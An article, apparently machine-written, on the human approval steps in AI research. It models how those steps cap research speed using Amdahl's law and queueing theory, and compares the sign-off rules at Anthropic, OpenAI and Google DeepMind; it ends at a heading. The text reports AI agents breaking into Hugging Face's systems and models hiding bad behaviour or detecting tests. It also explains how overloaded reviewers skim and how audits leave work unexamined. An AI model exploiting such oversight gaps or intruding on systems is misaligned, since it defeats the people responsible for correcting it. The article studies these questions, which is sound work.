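# Human approval steps kept by choice in automated AI research

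## Approval steps that stay human by choice

AI research and development includes finding ideas for better AI models, writing code, running experiments, training and testing models, and deciding what to release. Until about 2023, people did nearly all of this work. By late 2026, AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) wrote most of the code at the leading companies and ran a growing share of the experiments. People still approved the largest training runs, the safety assessments and the releases.

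An approval step, or sign-off step, is a point where work may not continue until a person has approved it. Some steps in AI research stay with people because AI does them badly. Steps kept by choice would stay with people even if AI did them well, because of a company's rules, a lack of trust in AI or a law. These steps matter for forecasting AI progress. Many forecasters think that AI able to do AI research would build its successors ever faster, in an "intelligence explosion", but a step that waits for a person's approval does not automatically speed up when the AI does.

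### One research cycle

Research at most frontier AI companies, whose models are at or near the highest capability reached so far, depends mainly on research scientists and research engineers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes research scientists as proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and dividing up the computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing and fix bugs. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the same work into more than sixty tasks, but six stages are enough to show where people approve things.

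A research cycle starts when a senior researcher decides that a problem is worth the team's time, usually without a formal approval. Agents can already do much of the work that follows. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 experiment in which the company gave agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 in computing. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. People had also picked the problem and written the scoring rules, though the agents designed every experiment themselves.

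*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety lab Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's figure that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase in November 2026. An engineer's approval used to be the ordinary sign-off for each code change. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can be merged.

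Whether an experiment needs approval depends mostly on its size. An agent that requests a few chips for an hour is less likely to need approval than one that requests a large part of the company's computers for a week. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose, among other things, how much computing power agents may use without asking.

If the small experiments go well, someone proposes a large training run, the computation that produces or updates a model. A person approves the run, which can take weeks or months and cost a very large sum.

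Safety testing happens partly during training and partly afterwards. Agents generate much of the test material, then filter and summarise the results. People decide whether the results are good enough. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

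Release, the last stage, consists of two events. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates internal deployment, when the company's own staff and systems start using a model, from external deployment to customers. Internal deployment matters more for the speed of research, because a new model cannot help build the next one until someone deploys it inside the company. Companies often do this well before they release the model to the public.

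### Inability and choice

People handle several of these approval steps, but for different reasons. The reasons can be told apart by asking what would change if AI became better at the task.

To test how well its models choose what to try next in an investigation, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed the models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. The comparison favors the models because Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the human had gone wrong. Still, the improvement is clear enough, and Anthropic thinks research taste may be another skill that AI lacks for a time and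 then acquires. If so, people will make fewer of these choices even if no rule changes.

When a large training run needs a human signature, a model that could read and weigh all the safety evidence as well as the chief scientist would still lack the authority to start the run. Under Pistillo and colleagues' definition, AI R&D passes wholly to agents only when they have both the capability and the authority to do every part of it. Agents can become more capable as models improve, but someone who holds the authority has to grant it to them.

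The test is hard to apply while AI is still bad at a task, because nobody has to say whether they would hand it over. For years, a company may seem to keep a person on a step only because models can't do it, then still want a person there once a model can. Another may praise human judgement but drop the human as soon as a model's judgement is good enough. Much of what people still do in AI research has not yet been tested this way.

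### Company policy, distrust and law

Three grounds can keep a step human once AI is able to do it, and different people have the power to lift each.

The simplest reason an approval step stays human is company policy. A company can rewrite its own rules, in principle in a day, without outside consent. OpenAI showed in August 2026 how easily such rules can change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the revision that followed after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI presented the revision as part of a general tightening of standards, but a company could loosen its rules just as freely.

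Distrust is different because no one can simply repeal it. The AI may be able to do the task, but the people in charge lack good evidence that it will do it as they intend, which is the problem of alignment. Evidence can change that, but making models more capable does not necessarily produce it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, models are getting better at hiding bad behaviour and at noticing when they are being tested, and standard alignment tests have recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. A stronger model could therefore be better at a task and harder to trust with it. Distrust also has a weakness as a reason for keeping human approval, because the company itself usually decides how much evidence is enough.

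A legal requirement for human approval is the hardest kind to remove, because a legislature has to amend or repeal it, but it is also the slowest to put in place. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) still listed minimum levels of human involvement in AI R&D among the things policymakers might have to decide on. California and New York already require large developers to publish safety frameworks or protocols. These laws are weaker than a requirement to keep a person in place, but they let outsiders notice when a company changes its policy.

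### The approval of a large training run

In practice the grounds overlap. OpenAI's handling of its largest training runs in 2026 is a good example.

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and receives a score that rewards success. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Its stated reason, quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, was to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", which openly expresses distrust. Policy was also a reason. OpenAI had early signs that its coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development at that level even if the company never plans to release the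 model.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires to a "safety case", the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The training team writes the safety case. A colleague from outside the team then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it, and the team has to respond. The file goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

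If a high-priority safety alert goes unanswered past a set time, the run pauses automatically, but a run can begin or continue only with people's consent.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May, explains how the company's safety practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It applies parts of the *Preparedness Framework*, which also contains practices that go beyond current law. Some of the same procedures serve both legal duties and the company's own choices, so it is hard for outsiders to tell the two apart.

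The approval step could survive the loss of any one of its three grounds. If California repealed its act, OpenAI's internal vetoes would still stand. If OpenAI deleted the vetoes, leaders who doubted a model could still hold a run back, as the company did in August, before it published the September guidelines. If strong evidence of alignment arrived, the run would still need the senior leaders' consent. Having several grounds makes the step more secure than having one, but OpenAI controls two of the three, so the step is less secure than it would be with three independent grounds.

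### Work, review and decisions

Approving a training run is only one kind of human task in AI research, and AI has been taking over the others at very different speeds. Pistillo and colleagues call this process "handoff" and divide it into three parts. Work includes tasks such as writing code and preparing data. Review means checking what the agents did for quality and for signs of dangerous behaviour. Decision-making covers both setting research direction and authorization, which means deciding whether to allow an action whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if the decision were wrong.

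Epoch AI rates each research task on a scale from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At level 4, AI "leads": it does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the output. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applies the scale to the company's own work. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and they read that rise as a sign that safety assessments and deployment decisions are increasingly passing to agents. The scale does not really support this reading, because a person still approves the output at level 4. Anthropic also found no measured part of its research in which Claude worked fully autonomously. The figure does suggest that a good deal of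 AI research is now just below the top of the scale, where AI may fall short of level 5 as much because people withhold permission as because it lacks skill.

Review has also become much more automated. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

Decision-making has shifted to AI the least. Pistillo and colleagues find that people still set the broad direction and that consequential go or no-go calls remain with senior staff, such as chief executives and chief scientists, or with safety committees. There are decent reasons to expect these calls to stay human longest. No company could hire enough people to read everything its agents write, but training runs are few enough for a handful of executives to consider each one. The stakes are also high and the act may be impossible to undo, so a later review is a poor substitute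 for prior approval. Pistillo and colleagues add that a misaligned choice may be harder to spot in a high-level decision than in a narrow task, which is another reason to be slow in handing such decisions to AI.

Humans may well keep authorizing decisions after they stop setting direction. They still set direction largely because they are better at it than AI, and that lead is shrinking, whereas they authorize decisions mainly because companies want them to. Even so, authorization may not stay human permanently. Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to begin delegating consequential decisions soon, and by their account the companies themselves expect complete handoff in 2027 to 2028. Anthropic has said it is considering requiring people to review and approve certain decisions, but it has not said which.

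### Why a slow step matters more as the rest speeds up

The pressure to delegate approvals comes largely from the growing share of time they take as other work speeds up. If a research cycle takes 100 days and five of those are spent waiting for approvals, few people would complain. If AI then does everything else ten times faster, the other 95 days shrink to nine and a half, and the five days of waiting become about a third of the cycle. If AI does everything else a hundred times faster, that work takes less than a day, and most of the cycle is spent waiting for people to decide.

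The temptation to cut the waiting grows as the rest of the cycle gets faster. Bringing approvals down from five days to one would have shortened the original cycle by 4%. In the fastest version, it would shorten the cycle from about six days to two. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, rests on the same reasoning. Pistillo and colleagues apply it to AI companies, arguing that each further piece of automation brings a bigger gain than the one before, so companies give up more and more by holding back. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. This does show how quickly people become the slow part, but it is weak evidence about approvals in particular, because it covers every kind of human input and an idle session matters little if the person is busy with ten others.

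The pressure on a sign-off step therefore grows as the rest of the process improves, and it should be strongest at the companies that have automated most. How much do these steps slow research? And do they last, when a company can abolish a step, hand it to an AI reviewer, or keep it as a signature given without judgement?

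## How a fixed human step caps the speed of research

Amdahl's law gives the most that a process can speed up when one part of it keeps its old pace. Amdahl (1967) made the argument about computers, at a time when some engineers thought that the next big advances would come only from linking many processors together. He pointed out that about 40% of the instructions computers executed managed data, and that this work seemed to have to run in sequence. Engineers might halve that share, but what remained would alone limit a machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one, however many processors they added.

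Amdahl's paper has no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, wrote out the formula that people now use, while arguing that they were misusing it. It carries over to research easily. Call the original length of a research cycle 1. Human steps take a share h of that time and go on taking it. AI does the remaining 1 − h at s times the old speed, so that part now lasts (1 − h)/s. The speedup of the whole cycle, S, is the old length divided by the new one:

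S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

As s grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/h. Better AI can't push S past that limit, because 1/h does not depend on s.

| Human share h | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the 100-day cycle with five days of approvals, the human share is 5%. If the AI works ten times faster, the whole cycle becomes 6.9 times faster. Another tenfold increase in the AI's speed makes the cycle only 2.4 times faster again, and all further increases together add less than a fifth to the cycle's speed. Even with a human share of 1%, an AI that works 100 times faster makes the cycle only about 50 times faster.

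The overall speedup is very sensitive to the fixed human share, h, when the speedup of everything else, s, is large. If s is 1,024, the number of processors in Gustafson's machine, the whole process runs 91 times faster when h is 1% and 24 times faster when h is 4%. Forecasting the effect of human approvals on highly automated research therefore requires a fairly precise estimate of h.

### Waiting time and working time

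Most of the time an approval takes is usually spent waiting, though the formula treats the human share as a quantity of work. A research chief may need two hours to read a safety case but take three days to sign it because the file arrived on a Friday, which delays the cycle by the full three days. More reviewers or better summaries reduce only the time people spend reading.

Suppose a research cycle contains 90 days of work that AI can speed up and one human approval that takes 3 days. If AI does the work ten times faster, the cycle shrinks from 93 days to 12, a speedup of 7.8. If AI does it a hundred times faster, the work takes 0.9 days and the cycle takes 3.9, a speedup of 24. At a hundred times the original speed, the agents could do work that once took 300 days in the 3 days they spend waiting for approval. The speedup can't exceed 31 however fast the AI works, because the approval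 still takes 3 days.

The approval matters much less once the cycle includes the time needed to train a large model, because faster coding does not shorten that computation. With 30 days of training, the original cycle lasts 123 days. Even if AI does the 90 days of work instantly, 33 days remain, and the limit on the speedup falls from 31 times to 3.7. Abolishing the approval would raise that limit only to 4.1, so the company would give up a human check on its largest training run to go about 10% faster.

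In general, if the other fixed delays add up to F days and the approval takes L days, abolishing the approval makes the fastest possible cycle 1 + L/F times as fast. For a three-day approval that gives:

| Other fixed delays | Fastest cycle with approval | Fastest cycle without | Gain from abolishing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 33 days | 30 days | 1.1 times |
| 10 days | 13 days | 10 days | 1.3 times |
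| 3 days | 6 days | 3 days | 2 times |
| 1 day | 4 days | 1 day | 4 times |

An approval step matters only when it is long compared with the other fixed delays. A two-week hold, as long as OpenAI's 2026 pause of some of its reinforcement learning, would matter even if training took a month, because it would lengthen the fastest cycle from 30 days to 44.

Other fixed delays will probably survive the automation of research. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because someone has to find, install and test each improvement, probably over several rounds. AI experiments have what Trammell calls serial depth, meaning that each computation has to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company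 run more experiments at once, but only advances such as faster chips make a single experiment finish sooner.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, tried to estimate such delays. Their forecast is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. They imagined an AI that makes the coding part of research about a hundred times faster, and estimated that research as a whole would go only about five times faster, because waiting for experiments, analysing them and deciding what to try next would still take time. They call the figure a guess, and they replaced the forecast with a new model in December 2025. Still, it illustrates how much of the research cycle may stay slow even without an approval step.

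Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out, however, that companies choose how long to train, weighing an earlier finish against the cost of computing power and other factors. If better algorithms made training 30 times more efficient, a company could use a factor of three to cut a two-month run to about 20 days, and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. When progress is fast, a model that takes months to train may be out of date by the time it is finished, so companies would have a strong reason to prefer short runs. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it, because each run could be somewhat shorter than the last.

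A three-day approval takes three days whether the run it precedes lasts a month or an afternoon. As other steps get faster, an approval that adds 10% to the research cycle today could become its largest delay within a few model generations, even if nobody changes the rule. The delay also recurs with every generation.

### Why the same delay can cost more or less

Two companies with the same three-day approval may lose very different amounts of time to it.

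The number of approvals matters as much as how long each one takes. Suppose the simple cycle, the one without training time, contains twelve approvals of a quarter of a day each instead of one long one. The total is still three days, so the limit is still 31. But if most of each quarter-day is spent waiting for a busy person to look at the request, the company can bundle the twelve requests into two meetings that take half a day each. The total then falls to one day and the limit triples to 93.

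Bundling means that agents work for longer between checks. How long they can safely do so depends partly on how often they make mistakes. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) calculates that an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 100-step task correctly only 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. For the work between two checks to have at least an 80% chance of being right, a person has to check every 4 steps in the first case and every 22 in the second. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent. An agent that was deliberately hiding something could get hundreds of steps right and then fail at the one that mattered, so a company that keeps approvals because it distrusts its agents can't use this calculation to space them out.

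A company can also put more work between approvals. Gustafson made a similar argument against Amdahl. He observed that people who get a bigger computer usually run a bigger problem in the same time instead of running their old problem faster, and that steps such as loading the program take no longer than before. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues ran three physics applications with serial shares between 0.4% and 0.8% on 1,024 processors. Amdahl's formula allows speedups of about 110 to 200 for such shares, but the team reported more than 1,000 for each application. These results don't contradict the formula, because it assumes a fixed problem size and the team ran larger problems on more processors.

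Approvals can work the same way if a company needs one per training run or per quarter, however much research comes before it. If agents a hundred times faster than people spend the full 90 days working before they ask for the three-day approval, they do 9,000 days' worth of the old work in 93 days, a speedup of about 97. The speedup is 24 if they stop for approval after each piece of work that would have taken people 90 days.

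This workaround makes the person who signs responsible for a hundred times as much research, and they can look at each part far less closely. The extra work may also be worth less than one would expect from its volume. Trammell argues that doing the same research twice is mostly worthless, so a larger research effort helps only if someone can divide it into different tasks and combine the results. If a new model can't be trained until the person approves, all the additional work has to be done with the old model, without anything researchers would have learned from the new one.

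The loss from waiting for approval also depends on what other work is available. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a company whose chips rarely sit idle because they run one team's experiments while another team writes code or studies its results. Likewise, when an approval holds up one team, the chips can run another team's experiments. The company then loses only the difference in value between the delayed project and the next one in line.

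That difference may grow. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that if a company today gave its best team all of its computing power instead of a fifth, the team would work only about 1.5 times faster, because it would still spend so much time coding. Once AI does the coding almost instantly, they expect the same increase in computing power to make the team about five times faster. A company that can gain so much by concentrating on its best project has more to lose when that project has to wait for human approval.

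Starting the review early can also reduce the delay. If senior staff read the safety evidence while the last experiments are still running, the review adds only the days it continues after the experiments end. This works well now because the experiments last long enough to overlap with most of the review. Once agents do 90 days of work in less than one day, a three-day review will add more than two days to the cycle even if it starts when the work does.

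Finally, researchers may move to work that needs no approval. Forethought describes a similar response to a shortage of computing power, in which AI researchers could turn to methods that need no long training run or large experiment, such as better prompts, brief additional training, or software that lets a model use tools. They could also learn more from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. If a company requires a signature only above a certain amount of computing power, all of this work could continue below the threshold.

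It is hard to say how much a shift to smaller work would weaken the cap. Methods that need little compute might yield a great deal once very capable AI works on them full-time. But a better training algorithm found in small experiments doesn't produce a better large model until someone does the large training run, which needs approval. The shift would probably make approvals less frequent rather than unnecessary.

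### When review grows with output

So far we have assumed that approval takes a fixed amount of time. That is reasonable for a handful of training runs a year, but it poorly describes people checking agents' code, experiments or requests for access, because the more the agents produce, the more there is to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Anthropic's prediction that if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development".

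Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how suddenly that can happen. Suppose a team of reviewers can complete m reviews a day, and a requests arrive per day on average. The requests come at random times, and some reviews take much longer than others. In the simplest standard model, the mean time from request to approval, in days, is

mean time = 1 / (m − a)

The formula is a special case of one that Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) use in *Queue & AI* to study people who check AI output. In their version, the wait before a review begins is the product of three terms: congestion, u/(1 − u), where u = a/m is the share of time the reviewers are busy; a factor for how much reviews vary in length, which equals 1 in the simple model; and the average length of a review, 1/m. In that model, adding the review itself to the wait gives 1/(m − a).

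Suppose a team can do 20 reviews a day. If 10 requests arrive per day, an approval takes a tenth of a day on average, including the wait. If 19 arrive, it takes a whole day. The agents' output has not quite doubled, but the delay is ten times as long. The average review still takes a twentieth of a day, and the rest of the delay is waiting. If 20 arrive, the queue grows without limit and the delay has no stable average.

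A company's reviewers could therefore keep up for months and then fall far behind after one modest increase in output. A small increase in review capacity can also shorten the delay sharply. At 19 requests a day, raising capacity from 20 reviews a day to 22 cuts the delay from a day to a third of a day. But agents' output can double again soon afterwards, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity does not grow just because agents can produce more code. Capacity may even shrink, because Chan and colleagues note that automation could lead companies to employ fewer researchers, leaving fewer people to check the results, and that the results might become harder for people to understand.

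Another remedy is to limit how much work enters review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) considers this for AI output in fields where errors have very serious consequences. With 15 requests coming in a day, the team of 20 would answer each in a fifth of a day. But if the agents produce 40 pieces of work a day, the other 25 are never reviewed. The queue is no longer long, but research advances at 15 approved pieces a day however good the AI is.

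AI can also help with the checking, but Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can make tasks wait longer even when it lowers the average human time per task. Their model counts all the human time a task takes, including repairs when an error slips through. In one example, a person needs about an hour to do a task alone. With AI, the person spends half an hour checking a draft, but in 15% of cases an error escapes and causes long repairs later. The average falls to 0.85 hours, but the occasional long repairs hold up everything behind them. Tasks therefore wait longer than they did without AI unless work arrives at more than about 76% of the rate the people could handle unaided.

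Their other result is more worrying for oversight. When the queue is long, each minute spent on one item delays all the others, so a sensible reviewer checks only the riskier ones. In one of their calculations, dangerous drafts become more common, and the added work raises the chance of error at which the reviewer checks a draft from 11% to 33%. The reviewer therefore skips more of the doubtful drafts just when there are more of them. This is a theoretical model, not an observation of real reviewers, but it suggests that the delays in the queue formula may never show up in a company's records, because overloaded reviewers can keep the queue short by looking less carefully.

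### The novelty bottleneck

Liang takes the idea that human effort grows with output and builds a general model of work with AI agents on it. A task consists of E small decisions. For a fraction of them, which Liang calls the novelty of the task and writes as ν, the agent cannot predict what the person wants. People then have four jobs: saying what they want, checking the results, correcting errors and splitting the task into pieces that agents can handle. Liang assumes that each job grows in proportion to the size of the task, so total human effort is

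H = (ν + c₁ + c₂ + c₃) × E

where the three constants stand for checking, correcting and splitting. A task twice as large needs twice the human effort. Better agents make the constants smaller, but as long as any of the four terms is above zero, effort keeps growing in proportion to the task.

Liang compared two kinds of agent in a simulation where 30% of the decisions were novel. People spent 0.84 units of effort per decision with the weaker agent, and 0.36 with a more accurate one that caught most of its own errors. In both cases, doubling the task doubled the effort. Liang likens this to Amdahl's law, with novelty in place of the fixed share. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is new insight that has to come in sequence, AI can speed science up at most about tenfold. Liang uses this to explain why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to compress a century of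 biology into five to ten years rather than months.

The model assumes that the decisions are roughly independent, that novel and routine decisions occur in constant proportions, that checking means looking at the output, that the person already knows what they want, and that the agent does not learn during the task. Liang admits that the proportional growth is "essentially bookkeeping" given these assumptions, and that the simulations only illustrate it. Liang also makes a bolder claim, that human effort either grows in proportion to the task or stops growing altogether, and calls this the prediction most likely to be wrong. An agent that learned as it worked could need less and less guidance, and human effort would then grow much more slowly than the task.

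The model looks fragile as a forecast of what AI will be unable to do. Much of Liang's evidence comes from the tools of early to mid-2025, including a trial in which AI made experienced programmers 19% slower. The share of decisions that need a person is also changing. Anthropic's models, for instance, are getting better at choosing the next step in an investigation. If novelty is just whatever agents can't yet work out for themselves, it should keep falling.

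The model is more useful for steps kept by choice, though Liang did not write it for them. The constant for checking depends on how far people trust the agent. If a company requires a person to inspect, say, one in twenty of the agents' changes, it has set that constant by rule, and human effort will grow in proportion to output however much the agents improve. Gustafson's way around the limit, which here would mean doing more research between checks, also fails because the amount of checking grows with the amount of research.

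Bodkin and colleagues propose a check that would grow more slowly than research output. Independent auditors would select a sample of research pieces, each perhaps the product of hundreds of agent runs, and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. Work on a piece would stop only if those people failed. Because the auditors would examine only a sample, the company could in principle keep their number fixed as output grew, though each audit would then represent a growing amount of unexamined work.

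### Is *AI 2027* a bet against Amdahl's law?

The best-known argument about Amdahl's law and automated AI research took place on the forum LessWrong in April 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland had estimated that the software side of AI research would go 5 times faster with a "superhuman coder", 25 times faster with a "superhuman AI researcher", 250 times faster with a "superintelligent AI researcher" and 2,000 times faster with an AI far better than people at every mental task. Steve Newman replied in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that such extreme speedups are possible only if AI accelerates practically every detail of the work. AI research involves many activities, including collecting data, designing tests and managing training runs, and some are bound to be harder to automate than others.

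In the discussion below the post, Newman imagined 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and somewhat better at another 40, but is of little use for the last 10. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so research can't go more than 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection, and argued in their forecast that the speed of each activity does not limit the speed of progress, because AI can also improve the quality of the work. Suppose that running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does not speed it up at all. Amdahl's law then limits the work to at most twice its original speed. But if AI also picks much better experiments, researchers learn more from each one, and progress can more than double. Newman thought this worked for two factors that multiply each other, but not for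 a long list of unlike activities, where gains in one can't always make up for a lag in another.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, changed Newman's mind by explaining that the milestones refer to the AI's weakest relevant skill. A "superhuman AI researcher" by definition matches or beats the best human researchers at whatever would otherwise hold the work up, while running 30 times faster and in many copies. In Newman's example, an AI only as good as people at the 10 hardest activities would still do them 30 times faster, raising the ceiling on the speedup from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt thought the remaining question was whether AI researchers could make much better use of a fixed number of chips.

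In a follow-up post, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman accepted this and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. Newman still found the largest speedups hard to believe, questioning how fast AI would improve at messy tasks whose results are hard to check, and whether such speedups were possible with much the same supply of chips, data and human experts. Greenblatt replied that a hypothetical company with a few hundred mediocre researchers who thought 100 times slower than normal would surely fall far behind OpenAI, even with the same chips. If slow researchers would slow progress that much, fast ones should be able to speed it up a lot.

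Greenblatt was right about what the forecast meant. The reply also shifted much of the difficulty to building the AI, since an AI that is good at every activity presumably takes longer to build than one that is good at most of them. But both sides were arguing about whether AI would be able to do the slowest step well enough.

When a rule reserves a step for people, the company still has to wait for a person's signature, however well and fast an AI could judge the case. In Newman's example, suppose AI excels at all 200 activities but a rule bars it from 10 of them, which make up 1% of the work. The ceiling on the speedup is 100 again, and Greenblatt's factor of 30 is lost. Defining the milestone more broadly can't restore that factor, because the definition covers what the AI can do, not what people allow it to do.

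*AI 2027* forecasts research speedups that would leave less and less time for human steps. Even if AI did everything else instantly, a fivefold speedup would leave room for 73 days of human steps in work that would otherwise take a year. That falls to about 15 days at 25-fold, a day and a half at 250-fold, and less than four and a half hours at 2,000-fold. Human approvals are therefore compatible with the early part of the forecast, but not with the later part unless they become extremely quick or rare.

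An approval rule limits the gains from faster work more than the gains from better experiments. If every large run needs a three-day approval and no two approvals overlap, at most about 120 such runs can take place each year. The rule does not limit how much each run achieves, so if AI designs runs that each yield five times as much progress, the same number of runs will produce five times as much progress per year.

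Better judgement alone may be able to speed up research a good deal. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, rather than average. The median answer was 6.25 times. This was a small survey of friends, and the question was about human researchers.

A required signature therefore puts a firmer limit on how often a company can take an approved step than on how large each step is. An approver who wants to slow progress as well as inspect it would also have to limit the size of the steps. The faster the AI, the more a company would gain on its rivals by dropping the signature.

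## Which decisions people must approve now, under company rules and law

As of December 2026, hardly any law requires a person to approve a step in AI research. Almost all written requirements for human approval come from companies' own safety policies. These policies cover the release of a model better than its training, and they are weakest on who may relax the monitoring of agents. US state laws require large developers to publish safety rules, report serious incidents and, in Illinois, undergo audits. A developer could comply with these laws and still let an AI decide when to start the next training run, unless its own published rules reserved that decision for people.

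### Who approves at the leading companies

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026), experts at the company write a Risk Report on the dangers of the company's models, and colleagues check it for flaws. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and rule on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, learn of the decision afterwards.

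The board and the trust have to approve the Risk Report only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models would pose much the same danger anyway. The exception is well chosen, since a chief executive under pressure from rivals would find that argument very easy to accept. The board also has to approve any change to the policy, after consulting the trust.

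OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend approving a deployment, running further tests or strengthening protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, but it can't block a model by itself, because the leadership decides. OpenAI's November document on managing frontier risk requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards each time a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. The advisory group may examine the decisions at each stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), so its part in the required review is apparently optional.

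The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, sits above them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general issued a statement explaining why the state would not object. According to the statement, the committee can order extra safeguards and can even halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. But the committee has no duty to approve models, so a release goes ahead unless the committee stops it.

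Accounts differ on who prepares the evidence for these people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says it has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, different senior people now handle different risks. Jain and the executives who sign may therefore be the first to look at all the risks together, which would make their judgement more important than if one team had already weighed them all.

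Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) gives the decision to an internal governance body rather than a named officer. When a model reaches one of the framework's thresholds for dangerous abilities, that body must find the company's safety case adequate before the model is released to the public.

### Release and internal use

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so its two approvers do not have to sign one for every model. Each report covers all released models and the most worrying of those used only internally, including any that do large-scale research fully autonomously. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of the risks. For a model used only internally, it must do so within 30 days of concluding that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones.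 In the next Risk Report, it must then explain how it decided to deploy such models and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

The Responsible Scaling Officer also has a general duty to approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions. But the officer also interprets the policy, and so largely determines which decisions are relevant. A new model could start work on its successor well before the next full report.

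This arrangement delays research very little, because the company covers many models in one report and keeps working in the meantime. That also makes it a weaker check, since the company may start using a model in the way that matters most for an intelligence explosion before the fullest review of its risks.

OpenAI does more of its checking in advance. Staff may use a new model for ordinary work only after it has passed tests of its alignment and of how easily monitors can follow what it does. Some of the tests replay past sessions of Codex, the company's coding agent. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards the start of internal use as a major change in risk, since the model can then reach the internet, the staff's Slack messages, the company's source code and its internal systems.

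A model can do research on a very large scale before it faces this review for internal use. OpenAI counts work inside its isolated research systems as part of the research stage, which comes before internal deployment. In one example it gives, 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. To compensate, OpenAI runs this stage cut off from the internet, which limits what a model can reach but not how fast it can work.

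In 2025, Google DeepMind began reviewing safety cases before large-scale internal deployments as well as public releases when a model reaches its framework's thresholds for advanced AI research. Of the three companies' rules, this one most directly concerns AI building AI, but its effect depends on where the company sets the thresholds and who decides that a model has crossed them.

### Starting a training run

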